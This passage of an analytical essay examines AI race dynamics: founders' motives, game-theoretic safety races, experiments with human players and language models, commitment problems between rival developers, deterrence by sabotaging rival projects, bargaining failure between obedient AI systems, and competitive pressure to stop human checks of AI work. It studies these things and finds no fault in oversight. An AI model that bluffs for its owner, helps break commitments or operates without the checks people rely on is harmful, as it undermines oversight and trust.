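The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given reasons that resemble A's. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI in 2015 largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do if they controlled AGI. In a 2015 email made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told him that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with the company's direction, including its approach to safety. In March 2023, Musk and others signed an open letter to call for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic.

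In each case, people who distrusted a leading developer responded by founding another one. Most of the race models suggest that an extra competitor adds to the pressure on everyone, including the developers its founders trusted. The distrust may still have been justified, and the new company may have raised standards elsewhere by showing what was possible.

These accounts come from the founders and flatter them. People also start AI companies to get rich or because the work fascinates them, and a story about a more dangerous rival helps recruit idealistic staff. Barnett also thought Musk was an unusual case. He argued that the heads of Google and Microsoft look more like ordinary chief executives who want market share and profit. The other commenter agreed that most leaders of the largest technology companies see AI mainly as a business and do not believe in AGI.

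A developer can still have ordinary business reasons to fear losing. The commenter suggested that a company whose models were a few months behind might have to sell access to them at a loss while its competitors kept half their revenue as profit. A developer in that position would much rather win than lose, even if it felt no hostility towards anyone, so the fear of bankruptcy has the same effect in the formula as enmity. A well-intentioned company may also reason, perhaps correctly, that it can do nothing for safety once it has run out of money.

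### Do developers race because they want to?

Barnett thinks that developers race mainly because they rate the risk low or the benefits high. He starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a society decides how far to go with AI when progress raises incomes but brings some chance of extinction. The society should stop when the danger of going further outweighs the gain. People who disagree about the size of either will disagree about when to stop, and those who want to continue will look reckless to the more cautious even if competition isn't forcing anyone to continue.

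He argues that a company's choice resembles society's because each developer already counts a large part of what matters to everyone. A factory can dump its waste on other people, but extinction would kill a developer's own engineers and investors too. A catastrophe would also wipe out the founders' and employees' shares, which are worth billions. And if AI goes well, higher incomes and new medical treatments will reach many people besides the owners of the winning company.

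When pressed, Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI and may lead companies to take more risk than they otherwise would. He doubted that this makes progress much faster than would be best for society, because export controls, tariffs and future regulation may slow it down. The politicians who introduce these measures get the credit, while the whole world is harmed by the delay. He also gave little weight to the *unilateralist's curse*, the problem that when any one of several people can go ahead with a project, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. He argued that this is harmful if the project is bad but helpful if it is good, and that giving regulators a veto creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic person then decides.

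Barnett's point about extinction is correct but not enough to support his conclusion. In the calculation for A and B, a developer already loses everything in a disaster, yet they still drove the risk from 10% to 50% because they cared who won. His point about shared benefits is the important one, because it bears directly on how much they care. If losing were only slightly worse than winning, so that enmity was 0.1, A's limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.18, and A would add a percentage point of risk only if that raised its chance of winning by more than five and a half points. With no enmity and no distrust, the limit would be zero, and Barnett would be right. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much worse it is to lose than to win.

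A second gap would remain even without a rival. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to an ordinary person if it goes well and −100 if it ends in disaster. That person would accept a risk of disaster of up to about 9%. A founder who would also become immensely rich might value success at 50 and disaster at the same −100, and would accept a risk of up to about 33%. A well-intentioned founder would try to correct for this, but that is difficult for someone whose friends and colleagues are in the same position.

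Barnett's argument also applies better to extinction than to the misuse of aligned AI, because misuse would mostly harm outsiders and leave the developer in business. A developer in that position is more like Barnett's factory than he acknowledges.

The example of mutual distrust is both a genuine trap and a disagreement about facts and forecasts, though he describes the disagreement between developers as only the latter. A and B want the same outcome and differ only in what they believe about each other, yet each keeps adding risk, and both would gladly sign a deal that let them check each other's precautions. A disagreement about how dangerous AI is in general would be harder to settle this way, because inspecting a rival's precautions would not reveal how dangerous AI is.

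### A test, and the calls for a slower pace

Barnett proposed testing who is right by checking whether companies lobby for measures that would slow progress internationally. If they wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, he expected them to lobby for such measures while racing ahead in the meantime. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower pace.

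The test was fair, but a company's failure to lobby is weak evidence that competition isn't constraining it. The company might expect lobbying not to work, or fear a law that would apply to it but not to its foreign rivals.

Barnett's statement that he saw nothing of the kind no longer held by September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies supported Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. But a public endorsement commits a company to less than campaigning for a binding law does, and it may serve the company's own interests. A company in the lead would benefit from a freeze, and one that is behind would welcome time to catch up. Support would mean more from a company that expected to lose its position as a result.

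Barnett's view can also explain the calls to slow down. Executives may have been content with the pace in 2025 and later come to think that AI was more dangerous than they had supposed. They would now want everyone to slow down, even though they had never raced against their will. This explanation seems less convincing for those who were already worried. In the May 2025 exchange, the other commenter cited both Musk and Amodei as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more, though their estimates may have risen since.

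A change of mind can itself create a trap. A developer that used to prefer a general race may come to want everyone to hold back, but still fear doing so alone. The calls of 2026 are therefore reasonable evidence that some company leaders now prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but much weaker evidence of what those leaders wanted in earlier years. Finding that out would require knowing what they said in private at the time, or how they responded when a rival offered to slow down.

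The commenter who argued against Barnett claimed that most company leaders who think they might succeed in building AGI would like a year or two for safety testing as they approached it, but competition denies them that time. The commenter also thought that hardly any company or government would want an indefinite ban, even without competition. Leaders who want time for testing come close to the definition of a well-intentioned developer, but nobody in the exchange offered a survey or documents to support the claim that most leaders want it.

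### When careless winners set the example

Competition could defeat good intentions even if nobody made any of these calculations. If careful companies tend to lose, and other companies copy the winners, careless habits will spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied this process with simulated developers.

In the game, two developers must complete a number of rounds to reach a large prize. In each round, a developer can play Safe, which costs a little and moves it forward at normal speed, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it *s* times as fast. The two also split some market revenue every round, and the faster one gets more. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays Unsafe half the time has half that probability. Inspectors may also catch a developer playing Unsafe,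 and it then earns nothing that round.

Some simulated developers always play Safe and some always play Unsafe. Others start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move. Now and then, one developer compares its earnings with another's and probably switches to the other's strategy if the other has earned more.

If the prize is large and close, market revenue hardly matters. As multiples of the prize per round at normal speed, the average earnings are then roughly as follows:

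| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two Safe developers share the prize, and so do two Unsafe developers, who reach it sooner but may lose it to a setback. The Unsafe pair does worse than the Safe pair if the probability of a setback, *p*, is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of Unsafe development relative to Safe development. That threshold is 33% when Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast. But Safe play spreads only if it earns more than Unsafe play against a rival that is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% at the same relative speed.

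Between 33% and 78%, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all developers would be better off if everyone played Safe, yet Unsafe play takes over. With five developers, the zone extends to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then wins. Copying the rival does not solve this either. A developer that starts Safe against an Unsafe rival is behind after the first round, and switching to Unsafe only lets it keep pace, not catch up.

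The boundaries of the dilemma zone depend on how the game treats time. Because earnings are averaged per round, reaching the prize sooner raises them, and a 50% increase in speed makes up for a one-in-three chance of losing everything. Few people outside the companies would accept that trade-off. If only the total prize counted, joint safety would be better at any risk above zero, but Safe play would spread only when the risk exceeded two thirds, so the dilemma zone would run from 0% to 67%.

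When the prize is far away, market revenue matters more, and developers can end up too cautious. Suppose inspectors catch half of all Unsafe play, the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost 1. Safe play then spreads however low the risk is, even though two Unsafe developers would earn more than two Safe ones whenever the risk was below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that society should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they define social welfare as the developers' average earnings, and their game doesn't include harm to anyone outside the race. A regulator would have to add the public's losses before drawing the same conclusion.

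In the main version, only the developer that plays Unsafe can suffer a setback. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the setback also harms its rival. This doesn't change the boundaries when the prize is close, because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize. When the prize is distant, sharing the harm makes developers less careful. With the same market and costs but no inspections, always playing Safe does better than always playing Unsafe once the risk exceeds 64% if the setback affects only the Unsafe developer, or 74% if it wipes out both developers' earnings. A careful developer benefits less from its care when its rival can ruin it anyway, and the same reasoning applies when a developer counts only the risk it adds.

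The simulated developers copy successful competitors, as real companies do, but they have no intentions, good or bad. Real companies have founders, boards and employees with convictions, who may resist a trend for some time even when resisting puts the company at a disadvantage. The game shows what would happen without that resistance.

### How people play the game

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points,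 worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower if they had chosen Unsafe in only some rounds.

The expected earnings for players who never change their approach show how different these three groups were:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
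|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it, so the game is a Deadlock. At 60% and 90%, Safe is the best answer to Safe and Unsafe is the best answer to Unsafe, which makes the game a stag hunt. (Players who change course during the race complicate this. A single Unsafe move is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe, for instance.)

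Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to influence how often people played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round was 56% in both groups, and the gambles people chose did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

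The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the 60% group is only just statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear.) The lower risk may not fully explain the difference, because the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

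After finding that risk had so little effect, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In their fullest statistical model, the coefficient for this effect is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, that chance rises to about 65%.

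This is what one would expect in a stag hunt, where a player's best choice depends on what the other will do. It also suggests how a race could become dangerous even among people who don't especially like risk, as each responds to the other's cutting corners. But when the researchers used the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less cautious than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore come from pairs in which both players leaned towards Unsafe from the start.

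The effect that gives the paper its title is weaker still. In the fullest model, the coefficient for being ahead is −0.296 per step, so a player with an even chance of playing Unsafe when level has about a 57% chance when one step behind. This holds only when both players have just played Safe. If the player has just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The coefficient is also statistically significant only when the model includes the player's first move. Without it, the estimate is −0.238 and could easily be due to chance. The paper warns that none of these estimates shows cause and effect, since each move depends on everything that happened before it.

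The failed prediction about risk may be more informative. Suppose a player must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60%, Safe is better only if the player thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to play Safe. At a maximum risk of 90%, 3% is enough. Yet people played Unsafe equally often in both groups. The researchers attribute this to the pressure of competition. A simpler possibility is that many players paid little attention to the stated risk or did not work out what it meant for their earnings, which is understandable in a 20-minute task for a few pounds.

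An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people play without a rival. In this one, every participant faced an opponent under the same rules, so its results cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices competition caused.

The experiment also does not test the argument about adding to a rival's risk, which assumes that a disaster ruins both developers whichever of them causes it. In the experiment, a setback hit only the winner (or both players separately, if they tied), and the loser kept everything they had earned. At the highest risk, a player could even do better by deliberately staying half a step behind and letting the other gamble. If the risk were shared, a careful player could not avoid it by staying behind and might feel more pressure to race. On the other hand, people might be more reluctant to play Unsafe if they could ruin someone else. No participant could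 harm an outsider, so participants had no opportunity to act on any concern for the public.

### How language models play it

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*, with each model playing both companies. Han was involved in this study and the other two, so the three are not independent checks on one another.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. The risk was as private as in the human experiment.

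Players with similar averages played in different ways. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which suits a player who expects a cautious rival. People were much less consistent, and their games ranged from steadily cautious to steadily hasty, whereas most models kept to one or two patterns. Pham and colleagues also trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The opponent's previous move carried 48% of the weight in predictions for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

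The models' choices also depended heavily on a short instruction that described the head of their company, on a six-level scale from cautious to fond of risk. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model tested this way. A model that follows its instructions will apparently race as hard as those instructions imply the company wants, so its obedience does not reduce the pressure on the people who write them.

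It is uncertain how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from another company. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected earnings 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct figures for the current round, it played Unsafe 61% of the time instead of 52%. A model that plays Safe may therefore be avoiding a risk, or it may have failed to work out who is winning.

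## Why aligned AI does not end the rivalry

Suppose companies A and B have both solved alignment completely, and each knows the other has. Their goals still conflict because each wants the larger share of customers, money and influence over how the world uses AI, and having obedient AI doesn't settle how much each should get.

This does not have to lead to a fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some division that both would prefer. Political scientists have long asked why states so often fail to agree on one, and much of their answer applies to companies too.

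### A promise that B cannot rely on

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main answers. Rivals may hide their strength or bluff about it. Or, even if nobody hides anything, they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as the industry's future profits. If they clash, each loses 0.1 and the winner takes everything. Today each would win half the time, so a clash is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. But A's lead is growing, and before long B would win only 20% of the time. Neither can transfer anything to the other until then.

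| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Clash now** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Clash after A's lead grows** | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Best later split for B that A would accept** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Even split, if A could bind itself to it** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once its lead has grown, A can get 0.7 by clashing, so it will not accept less in a deal. That leaves at most 0.3 for B, and perhaps little more than 0.1 if A bargains hard. B can get 0.4 by acting now, so it does. Both would have preferred an even split, but B has no reason to believe that A would honour it.

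B acts because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack. Fearon says the same of declining states, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Here, the value of a clash to A rises by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7, while avoiding a clash saves only 0.2. If B's chance of winning fell to 35% instead of 20%, A could credibly leave B as much as 0.45, so B could wait. B could also wait if a clash were more destructive. If it reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, acting now would be worth 0.3 to B and waiting could be worth 0.4.

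The shift also has to be fast, because a slow one gives A time to compensate B along the way. If A could hand over slightly more than 0.1 today and 0.3 later, B would have no reason to act. This is one argument for contracts that share the gains early.

If A is well-intentioned, it might keep its promise even when it could get more by breaking it. Suppose B thinks that A will either honour the even split or leave B with 0.1. Waiting is then better for B only if B is more than 75% sure that A will honour the split. A's good intentions help only if B can be that confident in them, and B also has to trust whoever is running A by then.

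Fearon was writing about states, which have no court above them. Two companies in the same country can sign a contract that a judge can enforce, so the commitment problem is usually much milder for them. It returns if they are in different countries, if competition law forbids the deal, or if nobody can write the important terms precisely enough. For example, a promise to use a technological lead gently is harder to enforce than a promise to pay.

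The prospect of future dealings may not help either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. The threat of retaliation deters neither of them, because the victim would be dead. Companies that fall behind usually survive, so this comparison applies only if a lead in AI could permanently remove a rival from the competition.

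The advantage of going first can cause a similar problem when neither side is declining. If whoever moves first in a clash wins 65% of the time, moving first is worth 0.55. Each side then needs at least 0.55 to hold back, but they have only 1 to divide. Powell traces this to the same cause, because a side that chooses to talk shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that such an extreme case has often caused a war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, he finds none who thought that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. A first-mover advantage more plausibly makes other disputes harder to settle.

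The commitment problem remains even if A and B cannot divide the prize, as with being first to build superintelligence. A fair coin toss would be worth 0.5 to each, which is better than a clash. But the loser would get nothing and could still get 0.4 by clashing. Powell therefore argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too.

### What acting means for a company

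B could steal A's model, sabotage A's work, ask its government to restrict A, or refuse to slow down. Theft and sabotage are crimes, and a company caught committing them would probably lose more than it gained. Asking the government to restrict A is usually legal and may be sincere, since B might think A's lead is dangerous.

Refusing to slow down is B's easiest option, because B only has to carry on. If B keeps pace, its chance of winning never falls to 20%. This kind of clash does harm mainly by leading both companies to skip safety work, and much of that harm falls on the public.

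The commitment problem also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown. If B gives up computing power or a training run, it will be weaker in every later negotiation. Powell describes a later model in which Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to a fight if each one shifts power only slightly. A concession that shifts power suddenly, like giving up a mountain pass, can cause one. When Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize, the shift has to be fairly large. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a fight is certain only when the chance of winning shifts by at least 25 percentage points.

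AI might produce such a jump through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. If A were close to that point, B might refuse even a short pause that slightly favoured A, though the same pause would threaten B much less if progress stayed gradual.

### The leader's position

A's position is also difficult, at least if its lead is large enough to matter beyond the market. A could use the lead to keep B from catching up, but that would concentrate power in the few people who direct A's systems. If A holds back, B may take the lead, and neither can bind itself to restraint. If A distrusts B's judgement, it may decide that using the lead is the responsible choice, so B has reason to fear A even if A is unselfish.

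Solving alignment can make a competitor go ahead if only the fear of losing control was holding it back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because losing control is the smaller risk. If that risk were 30%, it would do better to hold back. If researchers then solved alignment and the risk fell to zero, it would go ahead.

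Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because a state must avoid three dangers to win: war with its rivals, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that destroys the political system the state meant to defend. Their argument uses the assumptions of people who favour racing, above all that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If this is true, rivals have good reason to attack the project, but otherwise there is much less reason to race.

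Aligning AI removes the risk of losing control of it, but might make war more likely, because rivals have more to fear from a weapon that works as its owner intends. Concentration of power would be a loss for most citizens, but the officials or executives in charge of the AI might see it as a gain. The claim that both sides would prefer joint restraint is therefore weaker once the AI is aligned, and depends on how much leaders fear war and value limits on their own power.

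As one protection, Katzke and Futerman suggest AI that puts moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Such a system would count as aligned only if its developer wanted those limits. A well-intentioned A might build them in while it still faced competitors. But it would have to do so in time, and a fast, secret race gives the public little chance to help decide what the limits should be.

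### Would states sabotage a rival's project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states in B's position to act. They introduce *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which states hold back from building superintelligence because they expect rivals to disrupt any attempt. Rivals' options range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

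The argument does not depend on anyone losing control of AI, though its supporters fear that too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains the commitment problem. A country might gladly let its rival build superintelligence if the rival could guarantee not to dominate others and to share the benefits, but a rival powerful enough to dominate everyone could also break any treaty it had signed.

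In the worked case, B acts now because it expects to be too weak later. If B could still disrupt A's project after A's lead had grown, B's chance of winning might not fall so far. If that chance stayed above 30%, A could credibly leave B more than 0.4, and B would not need to act now. B would depend less on the promise that A cannot make, because A would still be vulnerable to disruption.

That arrangement fails if A can secure its project against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better surveillance and defences ruled out sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. B might also strike early if it thought it would soon lose the ability to sabotage A's project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But A also needs strong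 security against theft. Some measures might stop thieves without making the project immune to sabotage, but many would also prevent sabotage.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has yet seen fully automated research lead to superintelligence.

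Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth 0 and rivals would stop the project nine times out of ten. Trying is still worth 1 on average, before expenses, while giving up is worth 0. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help without preventing every attempt, because it can steer a state away from the most dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defence. This reasonably supports deterrence as a way to slow a determined rival, but not the stronger hope that nobody would try. They also expect that a state would in practice stop at some point if the responses kept escalating, and further penalties could make trying worse than giving up.

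Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not succeed. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could plainly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also report that Fearon, in more recent work, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, the losing side would still have a deterrent and much less reason for a preventive attack.

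Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might persuade itself that a limited strike on data centres would not start a larger war. They expect a state building superintelligence to avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals do not understand what the technology could do, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win the race. That last belief would offer the leader limited comfort, since rivals would hold it only if the race were close.

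Covert sabotage therefore seems much more plausible than an open attack, at least while superintelligence remains a prediction. Companies could become involved in a conflict between states even if they wanted no part in it. A foreign government might target A's data centres, and A's own government might want more control over the company to defend them.

### When two obedient systems bargain

A and B might eventually leave their negotiations to their AI systems, which could fail to agree even if both obeyed perfectly. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation) calls this *bargaining failure*, meaning that each side ends up much worse off than it could have been under an agreement. Torges compares it to the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither government wanted a nuclear war but both came close to starting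 one.

One cause is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russia underestimated Japan's forces. Fearon explains that Japan had no good way to correct the mistake. Russia would not have believed a boast, and Japan's war plans would have been less likely to work if Japan had revealed them. A and B could face the same difficulty. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, a rival can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but not what algorithms run inside it. B might truthfully say that its unreleased model is excellent, but B would say the same if it were bluffing. An obedient AI would not solve this, because it would bluff if its owner wanted it to.

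Better information does not always bring peace. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War, which became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain about what he wanted. Similarly, B acts in the worked case because it knows how far A's lead will grow.

Aligned AI systems may also fail to agree because there are several good agreements and no obvious way to choose between them. Suppose two companies' AI systems are dividing scarce electricity. Plan 1 produces the most total value, while Plan 2 shares that value more evenly. If each system insists on a different plan, neither company gets anything.

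| | B's system insists on Plan 1 | B's system insists on Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's system insists on Plan 1** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A's system insists on Plan 2** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 5 |

Either plan is better for both companies than no agreement. But A's system might have learned that a fair deal is one that creates the most value, while B's learned that a fair deal is one that divides value evenly. Both rules are reasonable, and greater intelligence would not necessarily show that either is wrong.

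Torges uses a similar game to ask whether developers would coordinate. If A chooses first and B can see the choice, B does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, they may choose different plans. In one stable pattern of random choices, A chooses Plan 1 five-eighths of the time and B chooses it one-third of the time. They then choose different plans about 54% of the time, and on average both do worse than under the plan they like less.

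Repeated play can tempt both sides to hold out. A gives up 4 by refusing Plan 2 once, but gains 4 in every later round if B gives way. B gives up 3 by refusing Plan 1 once, but gains 2 in every later round if A gives way. Each can hope to profit from a short stalemate, though both lose if it continues. Torges expects a close race to resemble simultaneous choice and a series of product releases to resemble repeated play. Agreement is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may then be powerful enough to impose its own terms.

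A system might be committed to refusing bad offers, even when refusal leads to disaster, because a reputation for refusing makes it harder to exploit. Torges suggests that it could acquire this commitment through training, by imitating people, or because its developer wanted to commit before a rival did. If A's system is committed to accepting no less than a 60% share and B's to no less than 50%, they cannot agree. The developers could avoid this by building systems that accept any efficient deal, but such systems would be easy to exploit, so few companies would want them.

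The systems may also start with different assumptions about each other, so one may treat a threat as serious while the other takes it for a bluff. Torges thinks such differences are more likely when companies develop their systems separately, because each system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training.

Torges finds a parallel in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In a study by Henrich and colleagues, average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while average offers among Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%. People from different cultures may therefore disagree about what counts as a fair offer. Torges also mentions studies in which people cooperated less with members of other cultures than with their own group, but he considers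 them weak evidence because the cause might be distrust of strangers. These findings don't measure how often advanced AI systems would fail to agree, but they give a reason to test the systems against each other before relying on them to reach agreements.

### Could AI make better deals than people?

Capable AI systems might also help A and B avoid these problems. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could monitor agreements, reduce misunderstandings and make binding commitments possible. If A's system could bind A to leave B 0.45 in the worked case, that commitment would be enough, because both companies would do better than in a clash.

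But A's system is aligned with A, so if A later wanted to break the promise, a perfectly obedient system would help it do so. The system makes the commitment problem easier to solve only if A is willing to make it less obedient, either by giving it a rule that A cannot later remove or by giving someone else control over that rule. To rely on the promise, B would also have to confirm that the system contained the rule and that A had no other system without it.

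*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, which could serve this purpose if rivals could check it. The paper also proposes using AI to detect lies, which would help B find out whether A was bluffing or intended to break its promise. But A's leaders might sincerely promise an even split today, then change their minds or lose their jobs once A was stronger. Lie detection would therefore help more with hidden intentions than with commitment problems.

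These tools would also have to be available before A takes a decisive lead, because B has to decide while it can still win half the time. A technology that could make promises binding could also make threats binding, as Rendall and colleagues recognise when they mention coercive diplomacy. If A irrevocably committed to leaving B no more than 0.15, and B irrevocably committed to accepting no less than 0.4, their commitments would guarantee a clash.

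Advanced systems might instead reason together about what a fair agreement would be. Torges considers this possible but not guaranteed, because the method for settling a dispute can favour one side just as an outcome can. In the electricity example, maximising total value leads to Plan 1 and favouring equality leads to Plan 2, so the systems could disagree about which rule to use for the same reasons they disagree about the plans. Agents sometimes settle such disagreements, but intelligence alone doesn't ensure that they will.

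Companies could make agreement more likely by training their systems together, testing new systems against existing ones in a closed environment, or adopting the same negotiation software. They might also discover what works through trial and error, especially if early failures do little damage and development is slow enough for them to learn from one another. A race leaves less time for such learning. Torges warns that requiring each new system to be tested against existing ones could encourage racing, because the first developer would set the standard to which others had to adapt.

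He argues that developers should try to settle these matters before handing them to more capable systems. Before then, people know less about which agreement will favour them, so they may have less reason to fight over the details and more reason to avoid a disaster. For example, A and B would find it easier to agree on either electricity plan if they could not yet tell which company it would benefit. This argument is plausible for technical rules whose effects nobody can predict, but it is weaker for a slowdown, because the leader and the laggard may both know exactly what they stand to lose.

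Torges also considers having A and B build one system together. They would then have no separate systems that needed to bargain, and the race between them would end, which is why he tends to prefer this option when the race is close. But he expects the burden of running a joint organisation to push developers towards separate but compatible systems in many cases, and he knows of no real example of a merger meant to solve a coordination problem. Even if A and B merged, they would still have to agree on whose instructions the joint system should follow, and the small group giving those instructions might hold more power than either company had alone.

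## How keeping up moves decisions from people to AI

In the disputes described so far, people at A and B still told their AI systems what to do and could check the results. Competition also pushes developers toward *delegation*, which means giving an AI system decisions or checks that people used to carry out. A developer that delegates more can often work faster than one that delegates less.

### When the check is the slow part

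Suppose A's AI designs and runs an experiment in one hour, and a researcher then spends eight hours checking it before the next one starts. Each experiment takes nine hours. If B's AI is just as good and B skips the check, B finishes one every hour and gets through nine times as many. A developer can also check only some of the work:

| Share of experiments checked | Average hours per experiment | Experiments in 72 hours |
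|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 8 |
| One in four | 3 | 24 |
| One in ten | 1.8 | 40 |
| None | 1 | 72 |

A could hire eight researchers to keep its AI from waiting, but it would have to pay them all, and each result would still arrive eight hours later than B's. That delay matters a lot in research, where the choice of experiment often depends on the previous result. The gap also widens as AI improves. If both systems became twice as fast, B's output would double, but if A had one researcher who still needed eight hours, its output would rise by only 6%. B would then be 17 times as fast as A.

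Some work is hard to check however much time people have. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can accept the design and see whether it works, or reject it and go without any AI abilities they don't understand.

B does not always gain by skipping checks. Suppose one experiment in ten contains a mistake that a check would catch and that otherwise takes 40 hours to repair. Skipping the check saves 8 hours per experiment but adds an average of 4 hours of repairs. If each repair took 100 hours, skipping would add an average of 10, and B would do better to keep checking, regardless of what A did. The pressure to stop checking is therefore greatest when mistakes are rare, quick for the developer to repair, or mostly harmful to outsiders.

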